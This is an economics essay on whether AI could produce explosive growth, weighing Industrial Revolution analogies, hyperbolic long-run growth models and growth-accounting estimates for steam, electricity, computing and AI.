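The argument for an analogy with AI is that a shortage of one input limited growth in both periods. From 1600 to 1800, English towns and small-scale industry grew, but a shortage of land held them back. Coal and steam then made production less dependent on land, and growth sped up. Since about 1970 the information industries have grown in a similar way, and the input that rich economies cannot easily increase is now labour. If AI makes production less dependent on human labour, growth could speed up again. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly list an AI workforce that can expand with the economy among the main drivers of explosive growth.

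Labour would be a more important limit to remove than land was. In the worked example, fixed land reduced growth by its exponent times the population growth rate. Even with an exponent of 0.5, removing that drag would add only half a percentage point to growth when population grows by 1% a year. Labour's exponent today is about two-thirds, and capital, the other main input, can grow with output. Growth models in which machines replace labour entirely can therefore produce accelerations far larger than England's. The Industrial Revolution is evidence for this mechanism, but not for an effect that large. The shrinking role of land helped raise England's growth by about a percentage point, with labour still a limit. How much AI could raise growth depends on what the next limit is after labour.

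The shift away from land was slow, like the rise in growth. Land's exponent took a century to fall by about half. In the United States, farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870, 78% in 1900, 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990, according to Hansen and Prescott.

Hansen and Prescott also offer a reason why such a change might come without much warning. In their model, people can always choose between two ways of producing the same goods. One needs land, labour and capital, like a family farm, and the other needs only labour and capital, like a factory. At first the factory method is so unproductive that nobody uses it, and population growth absorbs any progress on the farms, so growth statistics show no sign of the coming change. But the factory method keeps improving, and once it becomes profitable at current wages and returns on capital, people and money start moving into it. Income per head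 then begins to rise, even though the rate of progress in each method has not changed.

The model doesn't predict when the switch happens or how fast the economy grows afterwards, because both depend on numbers the researchers chose. Hansen and Prescott set the factory method's rate of progress at about 1.2% a year to match growth after the Second World War, compared with about 0.1% for the farm method. When Hansen and colleagues applied the model to Clark's data, they set the productivity of the factory method so that people would first use it in 1745. In that version, 150 years passed before the factory method employed more than 95% of workers. A version for AI would need separate evidence on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper than labour and how fast it improves afterwards.

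Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution fit AI less well. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) describes an economy that passes from stagnation to modern growth through a period in which population growth absorbs part of the economic gains. In this account, larger and better-educated populations speed up technological change, which makes education more valuable. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them more, so population growth eventually stops absorbing the gains. If education made growth last, a technology that replaces educated workers would not obviously repeat the process.

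### Looking for the change in current data

Land became less important as English output grew, and the sign of this was that rents grew more slowly than output. The equivalent sign for labour would be total pay growing more slowly than output, which would reduce workers' share of income. That share has hardly fallen so far in the 2020s. In Hansen and Prescott's model, this would be normal just before a switch, so it is weak evidence about what comes next. But there is no sign yet that AI is making labour less important, as coal did with land.

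There are also reasons to expect labour to be harder to replace than land was. Coal could replace wood, fodder and muscle because they all supplied energy. Labour has far more varied uses than land had, including in industries such as health care, on which people spend more as they get richer. If AI replaces labour in software but not in hospitals, hospitals will make up a growing part of the economy and labour's share of income may stay high.

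A more sensitive measure would be labour's share within AI's supply chain, from writing applications and designing chips to building data centres and generating electricity. Suppose customers spend $100 on an AI service, and the seller pays $20 to its staff and $60 to data centres. The data centres pay $10 to their staff and $40 to suppliers of chips and power, and those suppliers pay $15 to their staff. Labour then receives $45 of the $100, more than twice the $20 recorded in the AI company's accounts. Researchers could estimate labour's share at each stage from present-day data, without guessing what future AI will be able to do.

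If labour's share of income fell steadily while AI grew into a large part of the economy, the analogy with land would look much stronger. Economic growth would depend less and less on the number of people available to work. But a fall over a few years could be misleading, because chip makers earn unusually high profits when chips are scarce, and this lowers labour's share even if machines have replaced no workers.

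## Projecting growth from thousands of years of world output

Economic growth had sped up before the Industrial Revolution. In the long-run data that Davidson cites, world growth rose tenfold from 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400, then tenfold again to 3% shortly after 1900. The first rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, another tenfold rise, to 30% a year, might take only a few decades, and such explosive growth would continue a pattern that is thousands of years old.

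But this pattern did not continue into the twentieth century. If the intervals had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next one would have lasted about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Instead, world growth peaked below 5% in the postwar decades and has since fallen to about 3%. Anyone who projects the old acceleration forward has to explain why it stopped and why it might resume.

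### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the best-known explanation for the acceleration. For most of history, better farming methods increased the population rather than average income. A larger population had more ideas, which raised output and so fed still more people. The loop works because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A farmer can copy a neighbour's crop rotation without taking anything from the neighbour, but they can't both plough with the same ox at the same time.

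The simplest version starts from the formula for output per head used earlier for England, with population P as the labour:

Y/P = A·(Z/P)^α

Suppose people have more children whenever incomes rise above subsistence, so that output per head always returns to the same level. Because the amount of land Z is fixed, P^α then rises in proportion to technology A, where P is population and α is land's exponent. Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If α is 0.5, a 1% improvement in technology eventually feeds 2% more people.

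Suppose also that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a rate of g·P. Population then grows at a rate of (g/α)·P. Multiplying this rate by P gives the number of people added each year:

dP/dt = cP²

where c is g/α. Under ordinary exponential growth, a population twice as large adds twice as many people a year, and its doubling time stays the same. Here it adds four times as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. The table starts with 100 million people and growth of 0.1% a year:

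| Population | Growth per year | Years until it doubles | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 500 | 0 |
| 200 million | 0.2% | 250 | 500 |
| 400 million | 0.4% | 125 | 750 |
| 800 million | 0.8% | 63 | 875 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.6% | 31 | 938 |
| 3.2 billion | 3.2% | 16 | 969 |
| 6.4 billion | 6.4% | 8 | 984 |

Under the equation, population doubles infinitely many more times in the 16 years that remain after the last row. The equation's solution is hyperbolic growth, P = 1/(c(T − t)), where t is the current year and T is the year in which population becomes infinite.

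Inventing may get harder as technology advances. If technology grows at a rate of g·P/A^β instead of g·P, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^B, where B = 1 − αβ. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9, B is 0.55. Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, instead of half as long, but population still becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of people looking for them rises fast enough.

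The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues were the first to fit such a curve, well before Kremer. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) recounts that in 1960 they used 2,000 years of population estimates to predict an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, though they were probably joking about the day. In the simplest version of the law, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until that date, so population should have grown by 1.5% a year in 1960, 4% in 2001 and 10% in 2016. Instead, growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. The date has now passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

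### Hanson's three phases

History might also consist of long periods of steady growth, separated by a few jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this pattern to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He took most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived early output from population figures. Hanson's preferred version, in a revision from 2000, has three phases:

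| Phase | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each phase as in the one before. If the next phase brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later abstract, Hanson describes a doubling time measured in days rather than years, and says the evidence only "weakly" suggests this.

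The range of weeks looks precise because it comes from just three past jumps, which happened to be of similar size. One of them, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting populations, isn't economic. Hanson also tried a simpler way of combining the phases, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It needed a fourth phase, starting around 1730, that he found hard to interpret. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

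In the preferred version, farming and industry carry equal weight at the 2020 crossover, so output should then grow at about half of industry's 11% a year, or 5.5%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because De Long added an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. That adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, but even with it, growth was slower than the model implied.

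For comparison, Hanson fitted a simple hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This isn't quite a fair test, because the versions with phases have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so the phases would fit better even if history had none. A smooth curve with no randomness also can't allow for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, which can shift everything that comes after them.

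### Roodman's random hyperbolic model

Roodman, who was then at Open Philanthropy, built a hyperbolic model that includes such accidents. In each instant, output changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + a random shock

Here s is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. The size of the shocks depends on the level of output, and each shock alters the path of output from then on. A run of the model can produce a history in which somebody invents the wheel a thousand years late, delaying the whole economy's development.

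Roodman fitted the model to 35 estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, output has to rise about 65-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Three other selections of data gave dates of 2041, 2060 and 2073. The calculated chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69, but this assumes the equation is exactly right, so it is almost no evidence about the real world.

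To test whether the Industrial Revolution followed the earlier pattern, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, refitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated the test for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of output exceeding the 90th percentile at any three given dates would be one in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. However, population growth accounts for almost nine-tenths of the rise in world output between 1700 and 1820, so the 1820 result may have less to do with factories than it seems.

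Since 1990, output has instead been lower than the model predicts. Roodman's fitted values imply growth of about 7% a year in 2019, twice the actual average of 3.6% for the preceding nine years. On the model's central path, output would now be about two-thirds higher than in 2019, but with actual growth of roughly 3% a year, it is nearly a quarter higher.

The date of infinite output has also moved as researchers have added data:

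| Year of study | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Population over 2,000 years | 2026 |
| 2000 | Output since 2 million BCE | 2004 |
| 2020 | Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000, De Long's series | 2022 |
| 2020 | Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000, Roodman's series | 2031 |
| 2020 | Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman's series | 2047 |

Three of the five dates have passed. In Roodman's own series, adding 19 years of data made the predicted date 16 years later, so the explosion remained almost as far away as before. His model predicts infinite population much later, in 2175, because it accounts for the fall in birth rates that von Foerster could not have seen.

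### The quality of data before 1700

Both kinds of model rely on estimates for the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that these estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

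An error in a single population estimate could erase the early acceleration in Roodman's data. His figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.064% afterwards. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 252 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slowed slightly. An error of that size is within the range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman adopted for that year.

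Figures for the more distant past are less reliable. Hanson used Kenneth Weiss's published estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and population density given in Weiss's paper imply 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

Maddison's subsistence floor of $400 a year also affects the early income figures. Roodman used it for every year up to 10,000 BCE, so his series assumes zero growth per head before then. Maddison's own estimates for the years 1 and 1000, $467 and $453, are close to the floor. For dates with no income estimate, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per head falling between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think that European incomes rose after the plague.

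Roodman tested how much such errors matter by scaling the early output figures down, with the largest changes to the oldest, and then scaling them up in the same way. The date of infinity moved only to 2050 and 2043 respectively, so it doesn't depend much on the general level of early output. But Garfinkel doubts the shape of the series, which stays largely intact when all the figures change in the same direction. Roodman also showed that a hyperbolic model fits the data since 10,000 BCE far better than a single constant growth rate does. Garfinkel would not dispute that, because his alternative is a one-off rise in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

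A commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but still preferred the smooth curve. A model with three phases has more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. It also fits badly after 1500, when the data are better and growth clearly accelerated. In Roodman's figures, population growth rose from 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1820 to 0.58% between 1820 and 1913. This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but a much weaker one against a gradual rise spread over several centuries, which would look the same in the data.

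Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect another acceleration than people often suppose. That follows if the Industrial Revolution was a one-time event, but not necessarily if it was one of a series of jumps in growth. Hanson bases his forecast on such a series, and it is far more extreme than Roodman's.

### The demographic transition and Davidson's reply

Kremer's loop requires extra output to lead to extra people. According to Davidson, this stopped happening in the richest countries around 1880, when parents began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Better technology then made people richer instead of more numerous. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept rising steadily.

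The break in the loop explains a good deal, but it can't account for steady growth on its own. World population kept rising for other reasons, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 7.6 billion in 2019. If technology's growth rate were proportional to population, as in the simplest version of Kremer's model, it should have risen almost fivefold. Davidson's account therefore also depends on ideas getting harder to find, so that a growing number of researchers produces only constant growth. Before 1880, rising output could increase the population fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, but afterwards it could not.

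He argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the loop. If AI systems can do people's work, in research as well as in production, then more output pays for more AI systems, much as it once led to more people, and those systems produce more ideas and so more output.

Roodman uses a simple example to show how growth can accelerate when an economy can increase all its inputs. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in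 the second. If labour could not grow with output, the acceleration would be weaker or might not happen at all.

Davidson's argument explains why an acceleration that stopped might resume, which extending the curve does not. It also makes the fitted dates less relevant. Roodman's 2047 comes from a model with the same feedback throughout history, whereas in Davidson's account the feedback stopped in about 1880 and will return only when machines can replace most human labour. The restored feedback might also run at a very different speed. Raising a person takes about two decades, while the time to build another AI system depends on chip factories and power stations, neither of which is reflected in the historical values of s and B.

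Davidson gave some weight to both the steady growth of the past 150 years and the acceleration of the past 10,000, and gave the acceleration more weight in longer-range forecasts. Economists have generally been more sceptical. In the most thorough survey he found of expectations to 2100, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. The experts were given growth figures for the twentieth century only, and none of the questions concerned AI. Their answers show what economists expected by default, but are weak evidence about what they would expect if machines could do most work.

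### What curve fitting alone can establish

Other curves fit parts of the same history but lead to quite different forecasts. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found the same pattern of constant amounts across countries and periods. If productivity is 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% now but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Extending this line therefore implies that percentage growth will slow, unless the yearly amount increases again as it did around those three dates.

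A prediction of infinite output doesn't by itself discredit hyperbolic models. Roodman treats it as a sign that the equation is being applied outside the range where it works, because something it ignores has become important, such as the time new inventions take to spread or the limits on energy and natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off as before and then collapsed almost to nothing. An accelerating curve can therefore come before a boom, a levelling off or a disaster, and we can't tell which from its shape up to that point.

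Long-run data show that growth of 2% or 3% a year has been normal only for the past century or so, so the fact that nobody alive has seen much faster growth is not a good reason to dismiss it. But the data can't be used to predict when such growth would happen or to give it a reliable probability, since both depend on whether machines can take the place that people had in the old feedback loop.

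## What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

At its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam power added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker, according to Crafts. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) estimates that computing and telecommunications added 1.5 points a year in the United States between 1995 and 2004. To raise American growth tenfold, from 2% to 20%, AI would have to add 18 points, twelve times as much. These estimates come from growth accounting. Several economists use much the same arithmetic to forecast the effect of AI, and most of them get less than one point a year.

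### The Solow residual

Taking logarithms of the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α) turns its multiplication into addition:

ln Y = ln A + α·ln K + (1 − α)·ln L

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is approximately its growth rate. If g_Y is the growth rate of output, and likewise for the other letters, then

g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1 − α)·g_L

TFP growth, the Solow residual, therefore equals output growth minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income.

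Crafts and Woltjer include land as a third input for Britain between 1800 and 1830. Output grew by 1.6% a year. Capital also grew by 1.6% and had a weight of 0.35, so it accounts for 0.56 percentage points of output growth. Labour grew by 1.3% with a weight of 0.5, which accounts for 0.65 points, and land accounts for 0.02. The remaining 0.37 points are TFP growth.

Any error in output growth becomes an equal error in the residual. The economic historian Charles Feinstein used the older estimate of 2.7% output growth and got TFP growth of about 1.45% for the same decades, four times as high. To check the lower figure, Crafts also calculated TFP growth from wages, rents and profits, as Clark does, and got 0.54%. Both of Crafts's results are low for an age of famous inventions. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives an average of 0.3% a year for 1780–1830 as a whole.

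The residual measures more than technology. It rises when workers move from poor farms to better jobs, and it includes every measurement error. It can also miss new technology, because a steam engine that a firm buys counts as capital. In 1957 Solow attributed seven-eighths of the rise in American labour productivity between 1909 and 1949 to technical change. Dale Jorgenson's later methods count better education and equipment as inputs, which leaves only about a fifth of late twentieth-century productivity growth to the residual.

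### Isolating one technology

A new kind of machine can raise output per worker because firms install more of it or because the work it does becomes cheaper. Crafts measured both effects for steam, adapting a method that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used for computers.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, so the extra horsepower added 0.022 × 3.9, or roughly 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth in output per worker.

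Crafts measured the cost of power as the yearly expense of one steam horsepower in a textile mill, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation. In 1900 prices, it fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the saving was £3.9 × 9.659 million, or £37.67 million. That was 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over forty years. Stationary engines therefore added 0.14 points a year in all, and railways, which ran entirely on steam, added another 0.07. When he published the study in 2004, Crafts raised the total for these decades from 0.21 to 0.31, so the second decimal place means little.

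The £37.67 million estimate is probably too high. It values all 9.659 million horsepower at the 1870 cost, but factories would have bought less power if it had stayed so expensive. They used about 1.67 million horsepower in 1870, and the saving on that amount alone would be £6.5 million. The true saving lies between these two figures, both of which are small.

Crafts and Woltjer bring together estimates of this kind for steam, electricity, and information and communications technology, here called computing:

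| Technology | Period | Points a year from more equipment | Points a year from TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Steam (Britain) | 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Steam (Britain) | 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity (US) | 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Electricity (US), with spillovers | 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
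| Electricity (US) | 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Computing (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Computing (US) | 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Computing (US) | 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

### Eighty years from patent to peak

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800, Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power. Steam matched water power only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Steam's largest effect on growth came after 1850, about 80 years after the patent.

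The engines were too expensive. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so a mill beside a good river had little reason to switch to steam. A steam horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which reached textile mills in the 1840s. Engineers pursued higher pressures in earnest only after physicists had explained why they saved fuel. The coal needed to deliver the same power fell from 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his design, 5 by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth.

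Steam was also still a tiny part of the economy: income from engines was about 0.4% of national income in the early nineteenth century. Even if steam power per worker had grown by 10% a year, the extra engines would have added only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate by Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower if Watt had never built his engine.

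Steam therefore accounts for very little of the growth in Britain's classic industrial decades, while a wider group of modernising industries accounts for much more. Crafts and Woltjer report estimates that these industries made up 29% of the economy between 1780 and 1860 and produced 65% of its TFP growth, with cotton alone producing 26%. According to von Tunzelmann, the inventors of the famous textile machines designed them for other sources of power, and steam came later.

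### Faster returns from electricity and computing

Electricity gave American growth its main boost in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. At first, factory owners often kept the layout they had used with water or steam, in which one long rotating shaft drove every machine. Machines had to stand in rows along the shaft, whatever order the work required. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work, build lighter single-storey factories and set up assembly lines.

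Most of those gains came from the new layout rather than cheaper power, so ordinary growth accounting doesn't count them as part of electricity's contribution. Economists call them spillovers. The economic historian Paul David estimated their size by comparing industries, and found that TFP growth had sped up more where the use of electric motors grew faster. Including his estimate raises electricity's contribution in the 1920s from 0.14 to 0.37 percentage points a year. Crafts had earlier put it at 0.54 points for 1899–1929, with nearly half from spillovers. The true figure for the 1920s could be higher or lower than 0.37, partly because the comparison between industries may attribute improvements to motors that had other causes.

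Computing raised productivity growth sooner. Crafts calculates from Oliner and Sichel's figures that it added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That is more than steam ever added in Britain, and the microchip had existed only since 1959. Yet in 1987 Solow complained that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be how much people had expected from computers.

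Part of computing's lead over steam comes from how prices are measured. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment accounts for a little under 0.2 of computing's 0.68 points. The remaining half a point is still above steam's peak.

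These lags suggest that AI might affect growth sooner than earlier technologies did, but we can't use them to predict when. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses a thirty-year lag for electricity and counts from the 1990s, when statistical machine learning became prominent. On that basis, AI should start to raise productivity about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move the date to the 2050s.

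### Why American growth stayed near 2%

American GDP per head kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity and computers spread. Growth in output per hour varied more, but it showed no lasting increase. It was 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1909, 3.3% between 1948 and 1973, 1.5% between 1973 and 1989, and 2.3% in the 1990s. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) gives an average of 2.3% for 1947–2007.

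Perhaps general-purpose technologies don't raise growth. An economy improves in thousands of small ways at once, and even electricity was only one of them. Robert Gordon credits the rapid progress of the early twentieth century to four clusters of inventions, in electricity, engines, chemistry and communications. But the industries based on these inventions accounted for only 38% of American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, according to Crafts and Woltjer. The other 62% was spread across the rest of the economy.

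Growth might also have fallen without steam, electricity and computers. Older technologies run out of improvements, and new ones may only have filled the gap. Computing since the 1970s fits this account well. The industries that produce computing equipment, software and communications contributed 0.43 of the 0.79 points of annual TFP growth between 1974 and 2012. Their share was more than half because progress elsewhere was so weak.

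How much slower growth would have been without computers depends on what people would have done instead. Productivity grew by 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990, and computing contributed 0.68 percentage points of that. If the money spent on computers would otherwise have produced nothing, growth would have been half as fast. Robert Fogel, who studied American railroads, reasoned that investors would have put their money into something with a similar return, so only the cost savings were a true gain. Counting only those savings reduces computing's contribution from 0.68 points to 0.27, and steam's at its peak from 0.41 to 0.21. Crafts thinks many economists would expect an answer between the two. Without computing, productivity growth in 1974–90 would therefore have been between 0.7% and 1.1% a year. Neither figure includes what the engineers would have invented instead.

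Computing probably kept American growth from falling further. The case for electricity is weaker, because productivity was growing quickly in the 1920s for many other reasons.

Aghion and Bunel use the same episodes to predict a temporary burst of growth from AI. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War, 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, and 1.4% afterwards. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in the mid-1990s and then fell to 1.0%. Until firms have finished adopting it, AI will add 1.3 points a year if it matches the electricity wave in Europe, or 0.8 if it matches the computing wave in the United States. The lower figure has better support. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computing's contribution rose by about 0.7 points during the American increase, which explains nearly all of it. They find that electricity's contribution in the United States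 rose by less than 0.3 points in the 1920s, even with spillovers, so it is hard to credit electricity with a 1.3-point rise in Europe.

Under either explanation of the steady 2% growth, AI could be as important as electricity without visibly changing long-run growth. This holds only if AI, like steam, electricity and computers, leaves most work to people.

### The same arithmetic applied to AI

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) forecasts the effect of AI with a version of Hulten's theorem. When one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, TFP rises by approximately that part's share of GDP times the proportional saving. The steam example has the same form. At the 1870 cost, the steam power Britain used in 1910 would have cost 3.73% of GDP. The cost fell by 49.4%, and 3.73% × 49.4% gives the 1.84% that Crafts calculated.

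For AI, the calculation multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP made up of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks on which using it would pay within ten years, the labour cost it saves on them, and labour's share of the value produced. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get a result ten times as high. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

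| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks on which AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu's forecast is at the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

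The largest disagreement is about how many tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who looked for tasks that language models could make much quicker. The 60% comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

Other forecasts built up from tasks or industries fall in the same range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up projections for 65 American industries and finds a gain of at most 0.9 percentage points a year. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimates that the boost to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 points in 2032, leaving GDP 1.5% higher in 2035 and 3.7%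 higher in 2075 than without AI. Almost all of this is a rise in the level of GDP rather than in its long-run growth rate, which is only 0.04 points higher after adoption ends.

### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast, although AI has changed a great deal since he chose the inputs. In June 2026, he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years and profitable automation of about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

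The 23% figure is the easiest to reject. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who found that AI would be cost-effective, at the prices of the time, for 23% of the vision tasks it could do. As Aghion and Bunel point out, using that figure in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In Svanberg's projections, the share reaches about 50% within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. AI of a given quality has become much cheaper since 2024.

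The 27% saving is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It averages two experiments, one on office writing and one on customer service, in which an early chatbot helped a person who still did the job. Current models can do many tasks from start to finish, leaving a person to give instructions and check the result. *AI Economics* (2026) discusses an estimate of 0.7–1.8 points a year, made by applying the same formula to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. This exceeds Acemoglu's forecast because it uses larger savings per task, not a larger share of tasks. But people tend to bring Claude the work it does well, so these savings are probably higher than the average across the economy.

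Acemoglu similarly objects that most research on AI and productivity concentrates on easy, well-defined tasks, while much of the economy consists of harder ones. This is a good reason not to apply the savings from one experiment to every job, but a weaker reason for keeping the 20%, since Eloundou's team was assessing the models of 2023. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating, Imas notes that agents such as Claude Code seem able to automate a very wide range of tasks. He adds that it is too early for them to show up in the data, and use at work has spread more slowly than the models have improved.

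Even much bolder assumptions don't produce a tenfold rise in growth. Suppose AI could affect 60% of tasks, was profitable to use on 80% of those, and cut their labour cost by 80%. With Aghion and Bunel's labour share, the TFP gain over ten years would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.57, or 22%. That is about 2 percentage points a year, enough to double American growth for a decade. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues amounts to 2.1 points a year.

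### Railways, research and free labour

Most of steam's contribution to growth between 1800 and 1870 came from railways. They supplied 0.16 of the 0.20 percentage points a year that Crafts found for 1830–50, and 0.26 of the 0.38 points for 1850–70. Someone applying this formula to steam in 1800 would have thought of pumps and mills. People already moved goods, so the formula could have included that task, but only if the forecaster had known that engines would one day pull trains. The formula cannot include tasks that nobody does yet. Acemoglu himself thinks AI would help most by letting workers do things they previously couldn't.

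Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points for AI also leaves out spillovers, which multiplied electricity's measured contribution by about 2.6 in the 1920s. The same ratio would raise the AI estimate to 1.8 points. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI, but the example shows how much spillovers could add.

The formula also doesn't cover the use of AI in research, which might raise growth for longer than cheaper office work would. Aghion and Bunel leave it out because they find it hard to quantify, and say their estimate may therefore be too low. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls such omissions the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, and argues that heavier use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth.

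Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes. If AI made legal research ten times cheaper and clients bought only three times as much, spending on it would fall by 70%, and any further saving would matter less to the economy. Jones and Tonetti's accounting of past automation suggests that counting only a one-off saving misses part of the gain, because a task done by machines keeps getting cheaper as the machines improve.

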